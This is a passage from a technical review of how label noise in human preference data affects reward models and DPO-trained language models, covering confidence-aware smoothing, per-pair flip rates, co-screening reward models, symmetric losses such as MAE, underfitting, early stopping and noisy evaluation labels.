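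α = (α₀N + contradicting labels) / (N + pairs in the group).

This is the shrinkage formula again, with a starting value of α₀ and N imaginary pairs. With α₀ = 0.1 and N = 100, α is 0.24 if 110 of 400 labels contradict predictions made with 75% confidence, and 0.06 if 20 of 400 contradict predictions made with 95% confidence.

With CALS, a label that contradicts the model therefore loses about a third of its effect on the update when the model is 75% confident (from 0.75 to 0.51), but almost none at 95% (from 0.95 to 0.89). The voting approach does the reverse, because it treats conflict with a confident prediction as the main sign of an error. CALS offers little protection against slips on easy pairs, but new labels can still correct the model's confident mistakes.

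The method also introduces bias, mainly when preferences are nearly even. Huang and colleagues prove that if a share p of people prefer A, and p is above one half, the model's predicted share becomes p² + (1 − p)². A 90% preference becomes 82%, which keeps about two thirds of its margin in log-odds, while a 60% preference becomes 52% and keeps only a fifth.

In simulated logistic regressions, the version of the rule that CALS is based on, given the exact probabilities, had a lower average test loss than training without smoothing. The team then tuned two language models, with 7 and 15 billion parameters, on UltraFeedback and Orca data. GPT-4 and a separate reward model both rated the results above those of DPO with the same starting weight. For the smaller model, this held at three different starting weights.

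### A flip rate for each pair

*When Human Preferences Flip* also keeps the recorded labels, but it replaces the constant ε in forward correction with a rate predicted for each pair. A small logistic model predicts this rate from the two responses' lengths, log-probabilities under the language model and implicit DPO rewards. For each measure, the model uses the average and absolute difference of the two values, so its inputs don't depend on which response won. The reasoning is that raters make more mistakes when the answers are long or hard to read.

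Training alternates between this small model and the language model. At a margin of zero, the push is 0.3 if the predicted flip rate is 20%, zero if it is 50% and −0.3 if it is 80%, so a high predicted flip rate can reverse a label.

The next table gives the accuracy of Pythia 1B on UltraFeedback, with the best result from four rival methods at each noise level.

| Labels flipped | DPO | Best rival | Pair-dependent rate |
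|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.2% | 70.8% | 73.1% |
| 10% | 61.8% | 65.9% | 67.2% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
| 30% | 55.4% | 56.9% | 71.0% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 54.1% | 70.8% |

Losing so little accuracy with 40% of labels flipped is impressive, but the test suits the method. The researchers created the errors with another logistic model, and flipped the label of every pair it gave a flip probability above 0.8. The errors therefore filled whole regions of the data, such as pairs of long responses, instead of being scattered. To make the match less perfect, they gave the fitted model only the length features, but its predictions still correlated at 0.94 with the actual flip probabilities. Human errors are unlikely to follow such a simple rule.

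The first row is more relevant to real data because it has no added errors. In that row, the method's accuracy was 2.3 points higher than that of the best competing method, but its answers won about as often as DPO's (66.9% and 67.0%).

The method depends on warming up the flip model before the language model starts to rely on it. In a separate test on the HH Golden dataset with 20% of labels flipped, accuracy was 98.6% with the warm-up and 85.0% without it.

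### Two reward models that screen each other's data

Removing a pair is simpler than estimating how wrong its label is. In *Two Minds Better Than One*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025) tracked each HH-RLHF pair over several passes of training. Most pairs had a low, steady loss. A second group had high loss and low accuracy, and they describe these pairs as either mislabeled or difficult. A third group had predictions close to chance. Training a reward model on half of the data, chosen from the steady pairs, led to a better language model than training it on all the data.

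Collaborative Reward Modeling trains two reward models side by side. If the assumed noise rate is 20%, the first model ranks the pairs in each batch by the recorded winner's margin over the loser and drops the lowest fifth. The second model trains on the remaining pairs and screens the first model's data in the same way. Each pass moves from pairs with wide margins to pairs with narrow ones.

The table shows results for a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained on HH-RLHF.

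| Random flips added | HH-RLHF, ordinary | HH-RLHF, screened | RewardBench, ordinary | RewardBench, screened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.1% | 72.4% | 66.5% | 77.6% |
| 20% | 66.5% | 70.4% | 65.8% | 76.2% |
| 40% | 60.0% | 61.1% | 64.4% | 74.4% |

The gains without added flips matter most, because the label errors in that setting were already in the dataset. Backward correction with a constant rate gained much less on the held-out pairs, reaching 69.2%, but the gap was smaller on RewardBench, where it scored 74.0%.

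### Learning how much weight each pair deserves

In July 2026, Qu and colleagues published a method that keeps the labels unchanged and trains a small network to give each pair a weight between 0 and 1. The network's inputs are the difference between the two implicit DPO rewards and their sum. Training it requires a measure of success other than the noisy labels, so the team translates each prompt into Chinese and back. With good weights, the language model should rank the two responses the same way for both versions of the prompt.

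They randomly flipped 20%, 30% or 40% of the labels in a Reddit summarization dataset and in HH-RLHF. The table gives the average weights the network assigned and the share of the total weight that still fell on flipped labels.

| Dataset | Labels flipped | Weight, correct label | Weight, flipped label | Weighted share flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 20% | 0.72 | 0.33 | 10% |
| Summaries | 30% | 0.69 | 0.39 | 20% |
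| Summaries | 40% | 0.56 | 0.41 | 33% |
| HH-RLHF | 20% | 0.54 | 0.39 | 15% |
| HH-RLHF | 30% | 0.54 | 0.40 | 24% |
| HH-RLHF | 40% | 0.52 | 0.50 | 39% |

The weights halved the effective noise rate in the easiest case but barely changed it in the hardest, because the network is worst at finding wrong labels when they are most common.

GPT-5.1 compared the weighted model's answers with those of ordinary DPO on 800 prompts. On summaries, the weighted model won 61% to 62% of the time at all three noise levels. On HH-RLHF it won 65%, 74% and 41%, with many ties in the last case. The best result came at 30% noise, where the weights had removed only a small part of the noise, so finding flipped labels can't fully explain the gains.

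A simpler rule did nearly as well in several tests. It sets each weight to the probability that the model assigns to the recorded choice, and it uses no second network. On summaries with 30% of labels flipped, it won 61.5% of comparisons, against 61.1% for the learned weights. With 40% flipped, it won 49.4%, against 61.1% for the learned weights.

Other methods use different signs of a bad label. Qu and colleagues describe two of them. PerpCorrect compares how predictable the two responses are to a language model, and MetaPO tracks how a pair's margin changes during training. Pan and colleagues' 2026 work on noisy preferences uses optimal transport, which matches two sets of points at the lowest total cost.

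### Wrong, difficult or unusual

A model's prediction can differ from a label because the rater made a mistake, because the pair is hard and the model hasn't yet learned what makes one response better, or because the rater belongs to a minority with different tastes. Only a rater's mistake is a reason to discard the label. Hard pairs may be the most useful ones to train on.

Suppose that 80% of the labels on a group of similar pairs favor A, and the model has learned that proportion. The next table shows how strongly the model would come to prefer A after further training with each adjustment.

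| Adjustment | Preference for A |
|---|---|
| Soften labels toward the model's own predictions | 80% |
| Confidence Aware Label Smoothing | 68% |
| Correct for a predicted flip rate of 20% | 100% |
| Flip every label that contradicts the model | 100% |
| Remove the fifth of labels with the lowest margins | 100% |
| Weight each label by the model's probability for it | 94% after one round, then toward 100% |

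The right answer is 100% if the labels for B are slips and 80% if one person in five really prefers B. The labels are identical in both cases, so no method that uses only the labels and a model trained on them can determine which answer is right.

Weighting each label by the model's own probability can reinforce the model's errors. Labels for A start with four times the weight of labels for B, so the preference for A grows, and the weights differ even more in the next round. The total push is proportional to the majority's lead and never reaches zero. Given enough training, even a 51 to 49 majority would make the model nearly certain. Softening labels toward the model's predictions avoids this feedback but preserves any mistake the model has already made.

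Some evidence suggests the problem is real. GPT-4 agreed with the recorded label on 82 of the 500 weakest held-out pairs, so flipping all 500 would have made 82 apparently correct labels wrong. Zhang and colleagues tested self-confirmation more directly by letting a reward model screen its own data. As they had predicted, this did worse than having a second model screen it.

In the overfitting experiments, Wang and colleagues found that the ordinary reward model reached a higher peak accuracy on the original held-out labels than the models with flipped or softened labels, but not on labels from GPT-4. A model cannot predict random errors on pairs it has never seen, so random noise does not explain this advantage, although Wang and colleagues conclude that the ordinary model was fitting noise. If the advantage is not due to chance, the ordinary model had learned something systematic about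 the raters that GPT-4 does not share. This could be a bad habit, such as rewarding confident nonsense, or a real human preference that flipping or softening the labels removed.

One argument for these methods is that the screened reward models gained more than four points in accuracy on HH-RLHF's held-out human labels. If screening had mainly removed real preferences, accuracy on those labels should have fallen. The two studies used different base models and different rules for handling doubtful pairs, so their results don't necessarily conflict. But average accuracy can rise even if a model gets worse at predicting a minority's preferences, because it can score higher by predicting the majority's choice more reliably.

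Another response is to use evidence from outside the model. A second reward model helps if it makes different mistakes, but two models trained on the same data will make many of the same ones. The ten models in the voting study differed only in the order of their training data, so averaging them reduces the variance from that order but leaves any shared bias. The translation test used by Qu and colleagues has a similar limit, since a model that always favors longer answers would pass it easily.

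Trusted labels, the most obvious outside evidence, brought little benefit here. When Qu and colleagues trained the weight network on a set of clean preferences instead of translated prompts, the language model's win rate rose in only two of six comparisons, by 0.8 and 1.5 points, and fell in the other four, by 0.6 to 8.9 points. They suggest that a small clean set may not represent the full range of preferences, even with accurate labels.

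The usual tests can't show whether a method discards minority preferences along with mistakes, because they compare each pair with a single reference answer from a held-out label, a reward model or an AI judge. A dataset with several raters per pair, such as MultiPref, would allow a better test. Researchers could train on one label per pair, use the method to discard labels, and then check the votes left out of training. A discarded label was probably a mistake if the other raters all contradict it, but if they are split, the method has removed a real difference of opinion.

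## Why noisy labels can leave a model underfitted

Most methods for handling noisy labels aim to stop a model from memorizing errors. But the noise, or too strong a remedy for it, can also stop the model from learning the preferences. This can happen when opposing labels cancel out, heavy smoothing keeps the margins small, the loss gives little weight to examples the model hasn't learned yet, or developers stop training too early. Noisy test labels can also make a well-fitted model look underfitted.

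### Opposing labels cancel

At the start of training, a reward model gives both responses in a pair about the same score, and each record pushes the margin between the scores toward the recorded winner by 0.5. If one response is clearly better but 30% of the labels are wrong, the average push toward the better response is 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.2. Smoothing with α = 0.1 lowers each push to 0.4 and the average to 0.16. If a fraction ε of the labels is wrong and the smoothing parameter is α, the average starting push is (1 − 2ε)(1 − 2α)/2.

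The reduction from smoothing matters less, because at this point it shrinks every push by the same factor, much like a lower learning rate. Flipped labels push at full strength in the wrong direction. Suppose eight pairs in a training batch show that raters dislike invented quotations. With clean labels, all eight push in the same direction. With 30% of labels flipped, their combined push points the wrong way in about 6% of batches and cancels exactly in another 14%. A pattern found in a hundred pairs per batch would hardly be affected, so noise should delay learning most for rare patterns.

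In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) describe this cancellation as a smaller effective batch size. They kept a fixed set of correctly labeled images and added randomly labeled ones. With 100 random labels for every correct one, a network still classified over 90% of handwritten digits correctly. For preference pairs, the same ratio would mean a noise rate of 49.5%.

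Rolnick and colleagues found that the network needed about 2,000 correct labels to reach 90% accuracy when there were ten random labels for every correct one, and 10,000 when there were fifty. With too few correct labels, a network may seem unable to learn a task when it only lacks data. They also found that the best learning rate fell as noise rose, and that larger batches could partly offset the noise.

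Noise continues to interfere once the model is nearly right. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) studies models that score individual steps of reasoning, and derives the average squared gradient at the correct solution. If q is the true probability of a positive label, this is proportional to

(1 − 4ε)q(1 − q) + ε.

When a model already predicts the clean label probabilities, flipping 20% of the labels leaves the mean squared difference between label and prediction at 0.25 for an evenly split example, but raises it from 0.01 to 0.20 for an example with a 99% probability. The clearest examples, which would otherwise barely change a trained model, therefore keep causing random updates.

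### Smoothing that holds margins down

Smoothing also limits how far the margins can grow, to 2.20 at α = 0.1, and flipped labels lower that limit further. The model can still rank responses correctly, but this kind of underfitting affects its probabilities and, with DPO, limits how much the language model changes.

Some recent evidence suggests that conservative DPO can perform worse than ordinary DPO when labels are noisy. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on UltraFeedback pairs. With 20% to 40% of labels flipped, conservative DPO's win rate was 1.1 to 1.6 points lower than ordinary DPO's. With clean labels, the two win rates were almost equal.

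### Why mean absolute error tolerates random errors

Some losses reduce the effect of wrong labels without an estimate of the noise rate. Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, call a loss *noise-tolerant* if the model that minimizes it on noisy labels is as accurate on clean labels as the model that minimizes it on clean labels. Their main example is mean absolute error (MAE), which adds up the absolute differences between the model's probabilities and the hard label. If the model gives the recorded class a probability of s, that class is 1 − s below its target of 1, and the other classes, whose targets are 0, have probabilities that sum to 1 − s, so the loss is 2(1 − s).

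With K classes, the losses for all K possible labels add up to 2K − 2, whatever the model predicts. A loss with a constant sum C is called *symmetric*. Suppose that symmetric noise replaces the true label with each of the other K − 1 labels equally often. If L is the loss on the true label, the expected loss is

(1 − ε)L + ε(C − L)/(K − 1) = εC/(K − 1) + [1 − Kε/(K − 1)]L.

The first term is the same for every model. The factor in front of L is positive when ε is below (K − 1)/K, which is one half for pairs. The model with the lowest average loss on clean labels therefore also has the lowest average loss on noisy labels.

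For a preference pair, half the MAE is 1 − σ(m), also known as the sigmoid loss. A model that gives the better response a 90% chance has a clean loss of 0.1. If 20% of labels are flipped, its expected loss is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26, which matches the formula's 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.1. With cross-entropy, unlike the sigmoid loss, the losses on the two possible labels don't add up to a constant, because the loss on an unlikely label can grow without limit.

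The guarantee concerns which model is best. It does not ensure that training will find that model or that the model's probabilities will be calibrated. MAE is linear in s, so for a 60% preference it is lowest when the model is completely certain. *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels* (Olmin and Lindsten, 2022) proves that no symmetric loss guarantees calibrated probabilities.

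### Why its gradient vanishes with many classes

Let s be the probability the model gives the recorded label. The gradient of half the mean absolute error (MAE) with respect to the logit has size s(1 − s), compared with 1 − s for cross-entropy. The extra factor of s makes the MAE gradient largest at s = 0.5 and close to zero when s is low.

This is useful late in training, when a low probability often means the label is wrong. Early on, it usually means the model hasn't learned the example yet. An untrained network spreads its probability roughly evenly, so s starts at about 1/K.

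| Number of classes | Starting push, cross-entropy | Starting push, half MAE | Half MAE as a share of its maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 100% |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 64% |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 36% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.010 | 4% |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.001 | 0.4% |

A higher learning rate alone can't make up the difference. With 100 classes, a rate 25 times higher would give unlearned examples updates of normal size, but it would make updates 25 times too large for examples that reach s = 0.5.

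### Failures on CIFAR-100

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Normalized Loss Functions for Deep Learning with Noisy Labels*, trained networks on CIFAR-100 with 60% of the labels wrong. The networks trained with MAE failed to converge. The team tried other learning rates, schedules and training lengths, and multiplied the loss by a constant, but none of this solved the problem.

Ma and colleagues showed that any loss becomes symmetric when divided by the sum of its values over all possible labels. Cross-entropy normalized this way no longer overfitted, but it was less accurate than ordinary cross-entropy. They explain that the normalized loss can fall when the model spreads its remaining probability more evenly over the other classes, even if it assigns no more probability to the recorded class.

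One remedy is to add two noise-tolerant losses together, such as normalized cross-entropy and MAE. The sum is still symmetric. On CIFAR-100 with 60% noise, it reached 48.1% accuracy, compared with 22.2% for cross-entropy, though it was about two points less accurate than cross-entropy on clean labels. On CIFAR-10 with 60% noise, it reached 77.6%, compared with 40.9% for cross-entropy.

*A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions* (Ou and Zhang, 2023) gives a different explanation, based on how much weight each loss gives an example during training. Ou and Zhang found severe underfitting even without label noise. On clean CIFAR-100 labels, a network trained with MAE classified only 10.3% of its training images correctly, while the same network trained with cross-entropy reached 99.97%. The network was clearly large enough to fit the data, so the updates must have been too small. Averaged over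 training, the updates with MAE were about 300 times smaller than those with cross-entropy, even after the researchers scaled both losses to the same maximum weight.

Normalized cross-entropy reached 31.6% accuracy on the training images for a different reason. Its weights started high but shrank too quickly. Adding MAE, whose weights grow later, compensates for this. Ou and Zhang's account seems more convincing than Ma and colleagues' because it also explains why MAE did well on CIFAR-10, where its training accuracy was 98.7%.

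It also led to a simpler remedy. Ou and Zhang shifted or divided the score gap at which MAE gives its largest weight, to suit the number of classes. With 50 classes and their chosen setting, dividing raises the weight of a typical example at the start from about 5% of the maximum to 42%. The next table shows test accuracy on CIFAR-100, with cross-entropy results taken from an earlier paper.

| Loss | Clean labels | 40% random errors | 80% random errors | 40% human errors |
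|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 71.3% | 39.9% | 7.6% | not given |
| MAE | 3.7% | 1.3% | 1.0% | 2.1% |
| MAE, shifted | 68.6% | 50.0% | 13.1% | 47.9% |
| MAE, divided | 71.0% | 60.6% | 24.4% | 54.7% |

Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2023), in *Enhancing Noise-Robust Losses for Large-Scale Noisy Data Learning*, gave much the same explanation. Their method adds a fixed number to the recorded class's score during training, so that its probability starts higher. On clean CIFAR-100 labels, this raised MAE's accuracy from 6.8% to 76.5%, slightly above cross-entropy. But with 40% of labels wrong, the same setting reached only 44.2%, below cross-entropy's 46.5%. Halving the added number raised MAE's accuracy at that noise level to 55.7%. Giving more weight to unlearned examples also gives more weight to mislabeled ones, which reduces the loss's noise tolerance.

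A loss that works with 100 classes can still fail with more. On WebVision, a collection of web images in 1,000 classes, three losses that had done well on CIFAR-100 reached 1% to 13% accuracy, while cross-entropy reached 62.6%. After Staats and colleagues adjusted the three losses for the number of classes, all of them reached 62% to 65%.

Research since 2025 treats the problem as unsolved. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) still describes MAE as hard to optimize and says that many newer losses overfit noisy labels anyway. *Learning Sign Language Recognition under Label Noise* (2026) warns that such losses can fail on a task with as many signs as its own, which has 2,731. *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025) instead uses losses whose gradient is zero or even reversed for examples that are probably mislabeled. That suits its purpose of finding label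 errors, but such a loss could also prevent a model from learning correct labels that are difficult.

### Do preference models have this problem?

With two possible answers, MAE gives each example roughly its maximum weight at the start of training. In DPO, the weight is exactly the maximum, because the language model begins as a copy of the reference model and every margin is zero. Training on two-way preferences should therefore avoid the slow start that ruins MAE's training on CIFAR-100.

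Nishimori and colleagues tested this on preference pairs made from images of handwritten digits, with higher digits preferred according to the Bradley-Terry model. They trained small reward models on 10,000 pairs. The table shows how often the models picked the higher digit, averaged over five runs. The ramp loss is a straight-line version of the sigmoid loss, and both are symmetric.

| Loss | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
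|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (the ordinary loss) | 89.8% | 73.9% | 58.3% |
| Sigmoid | 91.2% | 85.6% | 68.8% |
| Ramp | 92.2% | 86.8% | 70.8% |
| Unhinged | 77.7% | 74.0% | 61.6% |

The sigmoid and ramp losses did better even without added label flips, possibly because labels sampled from a Bradley-Terry model already favor the lower-reward option some of the time. If each digit's value is its reward, about 9% of the original labels favor the lower digit.

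The unhinged loss, 1 − m, is also symmetric but underfitted badly. Its gradient with respect to the margin m is constant, so training puts as much weight on pairs the model already ranks correctly as on those it still gets wrong. A noise-tolerant loss can therefore underfit two-way preferences, though not because training starts slowly.

DPO with the sigmoid loss also had higher win rates than ordinary DPO at every noise level tested on both HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, by 1.3 to 5.8 points. The ten random seeds behind each figure varied only the generated answers, not the training, so the smaller gaps could be due to chance.

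As with forward correction, a model that is confidently wrong about a pair barely responds to the correct label. If a model first learns that longer answers usually win, and gives a margin of −4 to a pair in which the shorter answer is better, the gradient of the sigmoid loss with respect to the margin has a magnitude of only 0.018. The model may never learn the exception, and average accuracy could hide this because exceptions are rare.

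Tests on text offer a rough check on the effect of more classes. Ghosh and colleagues trained small networks on four text datasets.

| Dataset | Classes | Clean labels, cross-entropy | Clean labels, MAE | Noisy labels, cross-entropy | Noisy labels, MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb film reviews | 2 | 88.1% | 88.1% | 64.7% | 73.5% |
| 20 Newsgroups | 20 | 80.1% | 78.9% | 64.4% | 73.2% |
| Reuters newswire | 46 | 78.4% | 80.8% | 46.7% | 63.6% |
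| RCV1 news | 50 | 91.3% | 87.3% | 79.1% | 86.4% |

The noise rate was 30% for the film reviews and 60% for the rest. With two classes, MAE showed no sign of underfitting. With about 50 classes, it lost four points on one clean dataset and gained two on another, so underfitting depends on more than the number of classes. These tasks may be easier to learn than CIFAR-100.

Quality classifiers usually have five or six grades, for which MAE would start at more than half its maximum weight. Underfitting should therefore be mild with so few grades and worse on a scale divided into 100 bins. No published experiment seems to have tested this by varying the number of rating bins. In *Robust Deep Ordinal Regression under Label Noise*, Garg and Manwani (2019) made two common losses for ordered grades robust to class-dependent noise, but they studied robustness and consistent ranking rather than the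 number of grades. Pan and colleagues describe noise-aware training as underexplored for reward models in general.

### Stopping too early

Neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorize individual errors. Olmin and Lindsten describe training as having two phases, in which the model first approaches the best solution and then moves away from it by overfitting. Developers therefore often stop training early. In a simple two-class task with 20% of labels flipped, early stopping still reached 98.4% accuracy on clean test data, compared with 99.2% after training on clean labels.

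Early stopping matters even with noise-tolerant losses. Ou and Zhang found that a model trained on handwritten digits with mean absolute error (MAE) memorized wrong labels if training went on long enough. They also made cross-entropy look robust by changing only the learning rate. Comparisons between losses can therefore depend heavily on when training ends.

Early stopping risks underfitting rare patterns because it applies one stopping time to every pattern in the data. Noise delays the learning of rare patterns most, so the model may still be learning them after it has learned the common ones and begun memorizing noisy labels.

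Noisy validation labels make it harder to tell when to stop training. Suppose that more training corrects the model's answer on 4% of pairs and spoils it on 2%. With 1,000 clean validation pairs, measured accuracy would fall only about once in 200 tries. If 25% of the labels are flipped, the expected gain shrinks from two percentage points to one, and measured accuracy would fall about one time in ten. A developer who stops at the first decline could easily stop too soon.

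Validation loss can be even more misleading. When 25% of labels are flipped, the average loss on a clear pair is lowest at a margin of about 1.1 and then rises as the margin grows, even though the model still ranks the pair correctly. Easy pairs that exceed this margin can raise the total loss while accuracy on hard pairs is still improving.

### The limit set by noisy test labels

If a model has an accuracy of a on clean labels, and random flips affect a share ε of the test labels, its measured accuracy is

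(1 − ε)a + ε(1 − a) = ε + (1 − 2ε)a.

When a test label is flipped, a correct answer is marked wrong and a wrong answer is marked correct. If 25% of the labels are flipped, a perfect model scores only 75%, and one that is 90% accurate scores 70%. Ghosh and colleagues use this relationship, generalized to any number of classes, in one of their proofs.

Solving for a gives (measured accuracy − ε)/(1 − 2ε), but using this formula requires knowing ε. A measured accuracy of 70% could come from a model that is 70% accurate with perfect test labels, 90% accurate with 25% flips, or 100% accurate with 30% flips. The formula also assumes that the model's mistakes are unrelated to the raters' mistakes. A model that has learned a bias the raters share will score higher than the formula predicts.

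Close calls limit a model's agreement with the labels in the same way, even when no label is a mistake. If 75% of people prefer one response in each pair, a model that always picks the majority's choice still agrees with only 75% of individual votes.

### How to diagnose underfitting

The most direct check is a small set of clean validation labels, for instance from having several careful raters label each pair. If a model is 90% accurate, 500 clean labels measure its accuracy as precisely as about 4,700 labels with 25% flips, and with clean labels the developer doesn't need to know the noise rate. But dropping every pair on which the raters split would leave only the easy ones and make the model look better than it is. A clean set is easy to keep in experiments that add noise. Afsharrad and colleagues, for example, added noise to the training labels but not the validation labels.

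Training accuracy then helps to separate underfitting from overfitting. Suppose that 25% of both training and test labels are flipped:

| Accuracy on training labels | Accuracy on noisy test labels | Accuracy on clean test labels | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 65% | 80% | Underfitting |
| 95% | 65% | 80% | Overfitting |
| 75% | 75% | 100% | A good model at the limit of its test labels |

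The underfitted and overfitted models have identical test scores, and only their training accuracy tells them apart.

Wang, Hua and colleagues (2019) give a real example in *IMAE for Noise-Robust Learning*, using CIFAR-10 with 40% of the training labels wrong. They measured how often each network predicted the recorded label, separately for correctly labeled and mislabeled training images.

| Loss | Correctly labeled images | Mislabeled images | Clean test images |
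|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 96.2% | 75.0% | 63.3% |
| MAE | 74.3% | 8.1% | 66.9% |
| Improved MAE | 93.1% | 6.5% | 81.5% |

Cross-entropy and MAE had similar test scores, but the network trained with cross-entropy had memorized most of the wrong labels, while the one trained with MAE had failed to learn a quarter of the right ones. MAE can therefore underfit with only ten classes. Staats and colleagues found the same on clean CIFAR-10 labels, where MAE scored 84.9% against 91.3% for cross-entropy. The improved version of MAE still gives the largest weights to examples near s = 0.5, but every weight is at least about a seventh of that maximum.

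A developer can run a similar test on preference data by flipping a small share of the training labels and tracking those pairs separately. The other pairs still contain their original errors, but if the model fits them poorly and rarely reproduces the flipped labels, it is more likely to be underfitting than memorizing.

Another check is to train a larger model. If it is more accurate on clean labels, the smaller one probably lacked capacity. Rolnick and colleagues found that larger networks tolerated noise better. With 100 random labels per correct one, a single-layer network scored about 40% on handwritten digits, while a convolutional network scored 91%. If a larger model doesn't improve accuracy, the next step is to train the original model with the ordinary loss, less smoothing or more steps. Changing only the loss raised the training accuracy of Ou and Zhang's network from 10% to almost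 100%.

The remaining test is to train on more data from the same raters. If accuracy on clean labels keeps rising, the model needed more examples to average out the flipped labels. If it stays low and training accuracy is also low, the loss, the training length or the model's size is a more likely cause. If accuracy on noisy test labels stops rising, the result is ambiguous, because a nearly perfect model's accuracy would level off too.

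## Measured effects of label noise on reward models and policies

A direct way to measure the harm from label noise is to add errors to a preference dataset at a known rate, train a model on it, and test the model on labels without added errors. Accuracy nearly always falls, but the fall alone doesn't show whether the model overfitted, underfitted or learned all it could from labels that contain less information. Training accuracy would help tell these cases apart, but most of the studies don't report it.

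### Random grades and shifted grades

Afsharrad and colleagues trained their symmetric ordinal model on HelpSteer2 after corrupting a share of the labels in one of two ways. Random noise replaced a label with one drawn uniformly from the seven grades from −3 to 3. Shift noise moved a label up or down by one grade with equal probability. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, a test that includes pairs whose worse response is longer and better formatted.

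| Labels corrupted | RewardBench, random | RewardBench, shifted | RM-Bench, random | RM-Bench, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.3% | 84.3% | 65.4% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 80.4% | 82.8% | 65.5% | 67.3% |
| 50% | 75.7% | 82.9% | 62.9% | 66.9% |
| 75% | 72.2% | 80.8% | 59.7% | 65.5% |
| 100% | 53.2% | 84.6% | 45.2% | 64.7% |

Replacing a label with a random grade is milder than flipping it, because three of the seven grades still favor the right response. Replacing half the labels this way reverses only about 21% of all labels and turns another 7% into ties. The 8.6-point loss on RewardBench therefore comes from a noise rate of roughly 20%, not 50%.

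With 25% random labels, performance matched the clean baseline on RM-Bench, but accuracy fell by 3.9 points on RewardBench. According to the paper, performance at this noise level matches the baseline overall. Small differences mean little here, since accuracy on the reasoning part of RewardBench rose from 61.9% with half the labels random to 72.4% with three quarters random, which can hardly be a benefit of extra noise.

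The results for shifted labels are less impressive than they look. A shift of one grade can turn a slight preference into a tie or a stronger preference, but it can never reverse it. Upward and downward shifts are also equally common, so they create hardly any consistent bias, although the paper calls them systematic and credits the learned cut points with absorbing the bias. Raters who always leaned one grade toward the response shown first would be a harder test.

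As the share of random labels grew, accuracy fell on both the training and validation labels. A model that had memorized all the errors would have kept its training accuracy high, so this rules out complete memorization but not partial memorization. The lower training accuracy isn't a sign of underfitting either, because with half the labels random, even a model that knew every original grade would match only 57% of the training labels. The simplest explanation is that the model had less information to learn from. Training on only the roughly 4,300 pairs that kept their labels would test this by showing whether the random half did any harm beyond replacing good labels.

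The same paper's run without added noise shows overfitting more clearly. The ordinal model predicted the exact grade for 60.2% of its training pairs, about twice its rate on test pairs. Some of what it memorized was probably rater error, but a model can also memorize accidental features of pairs with correct labels.

### How much more data noise requires

If noise only removes information, more labels from the same raters should make up for it. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, prove a result of this kind for DPO and for two relatives that use a squared loss and a hinge loss. They model each training example as a point on a sphere in many dimensions. Examples that call for one answer cluster around one direction, and examples that call for the opposite answer cluster around another. The number γ measures how tight the clusters are.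 With N labels and sufficiently separated clusters, the share of new examples the model gets wrong stays close to zero as long as

ε ≤ ½ − C · [(2 + γ)/γ] · √(log N / N),

where C is a constant. With enough data, the model can therefore tolerate any noise rate below one half. The fraction in brackets is 2 for fairly tight clusters (γ = 2) and 17 for loose ones (γ = 1/8), so loose clusters need roughly 70 times as many labels to tolerate the same noise.

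For a fixed γ, the number of labels needed grows as 1/(1 − 2ε)², apart from logarithmic terms. The guarantee for robust DPO depends on noise in the same way, but Im and Li's result covers the ordinary losses. Ranking responses correctly in this setting therefore does not require correcting the loss, although the correction still affects the size of the margins.

The proof covers only the early part of training, while the loss is within a constant factor of its starting value. Im and Li chose this period because developers usually fine-tune language models for a limited number of steps. Their theory therefore describes lost information but does not cover what happens if training continues until the model memorizes its labels.

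Im and Li tested the theory by training Llama 3.1 8B on statements about personality traits, where the model learns which of two short answers to prefer. In the model's internal representation, the averages of the two groups of statements were 18.3 apart for one trait and 5.1 apart for another, the desire to remove safety precautions. The model stayed accurate at higher noise rates for the trait with the larger distance. An instruction-tuned version separated both traits better and tolerated more noise, while a 3-billion-parameter model did worse on both measures. Im and Li suggest measuring this distance before deciding whether a dataset needs a noise-robust loss. The tolerable noise rates probably don't carry over to comparisons between long answers, which are harder to separate.

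Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) provide a rough check on ordinary preference data in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*. They trained standard Bradley-Terry reward models on 40,000 or 400,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, with and without randomly flipping 25% of the labels. The table shows the models' accuracy on held-out pairs.

| Base model | 40,000 pairs | 40,000, 25% flipped | 400,000 pairs | 400,000, 25% flipped |
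|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 68.8% | 66.0% | 72.1% | 69.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 74.5% | 71.2% | 76.6% | 74.5% |

Training on 400,000 pairs with some labels flipped produced about the same accuracy as training on 40,000 pairs with none flipped, so each label was worth roughly a tenth as much. Lost information alone could explain a loss of this size. In the simple task of estimating a preference share from repeated labels, flipping 25% of them makes each label worth a quarter as much when people are evenly split, and about a ninth as much when 90% prefer the same response. This comparison is only approximate, and some memorization may also have occurred, but it isn't needed to explain the accuracy figures.

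### The scaling study of September 2026

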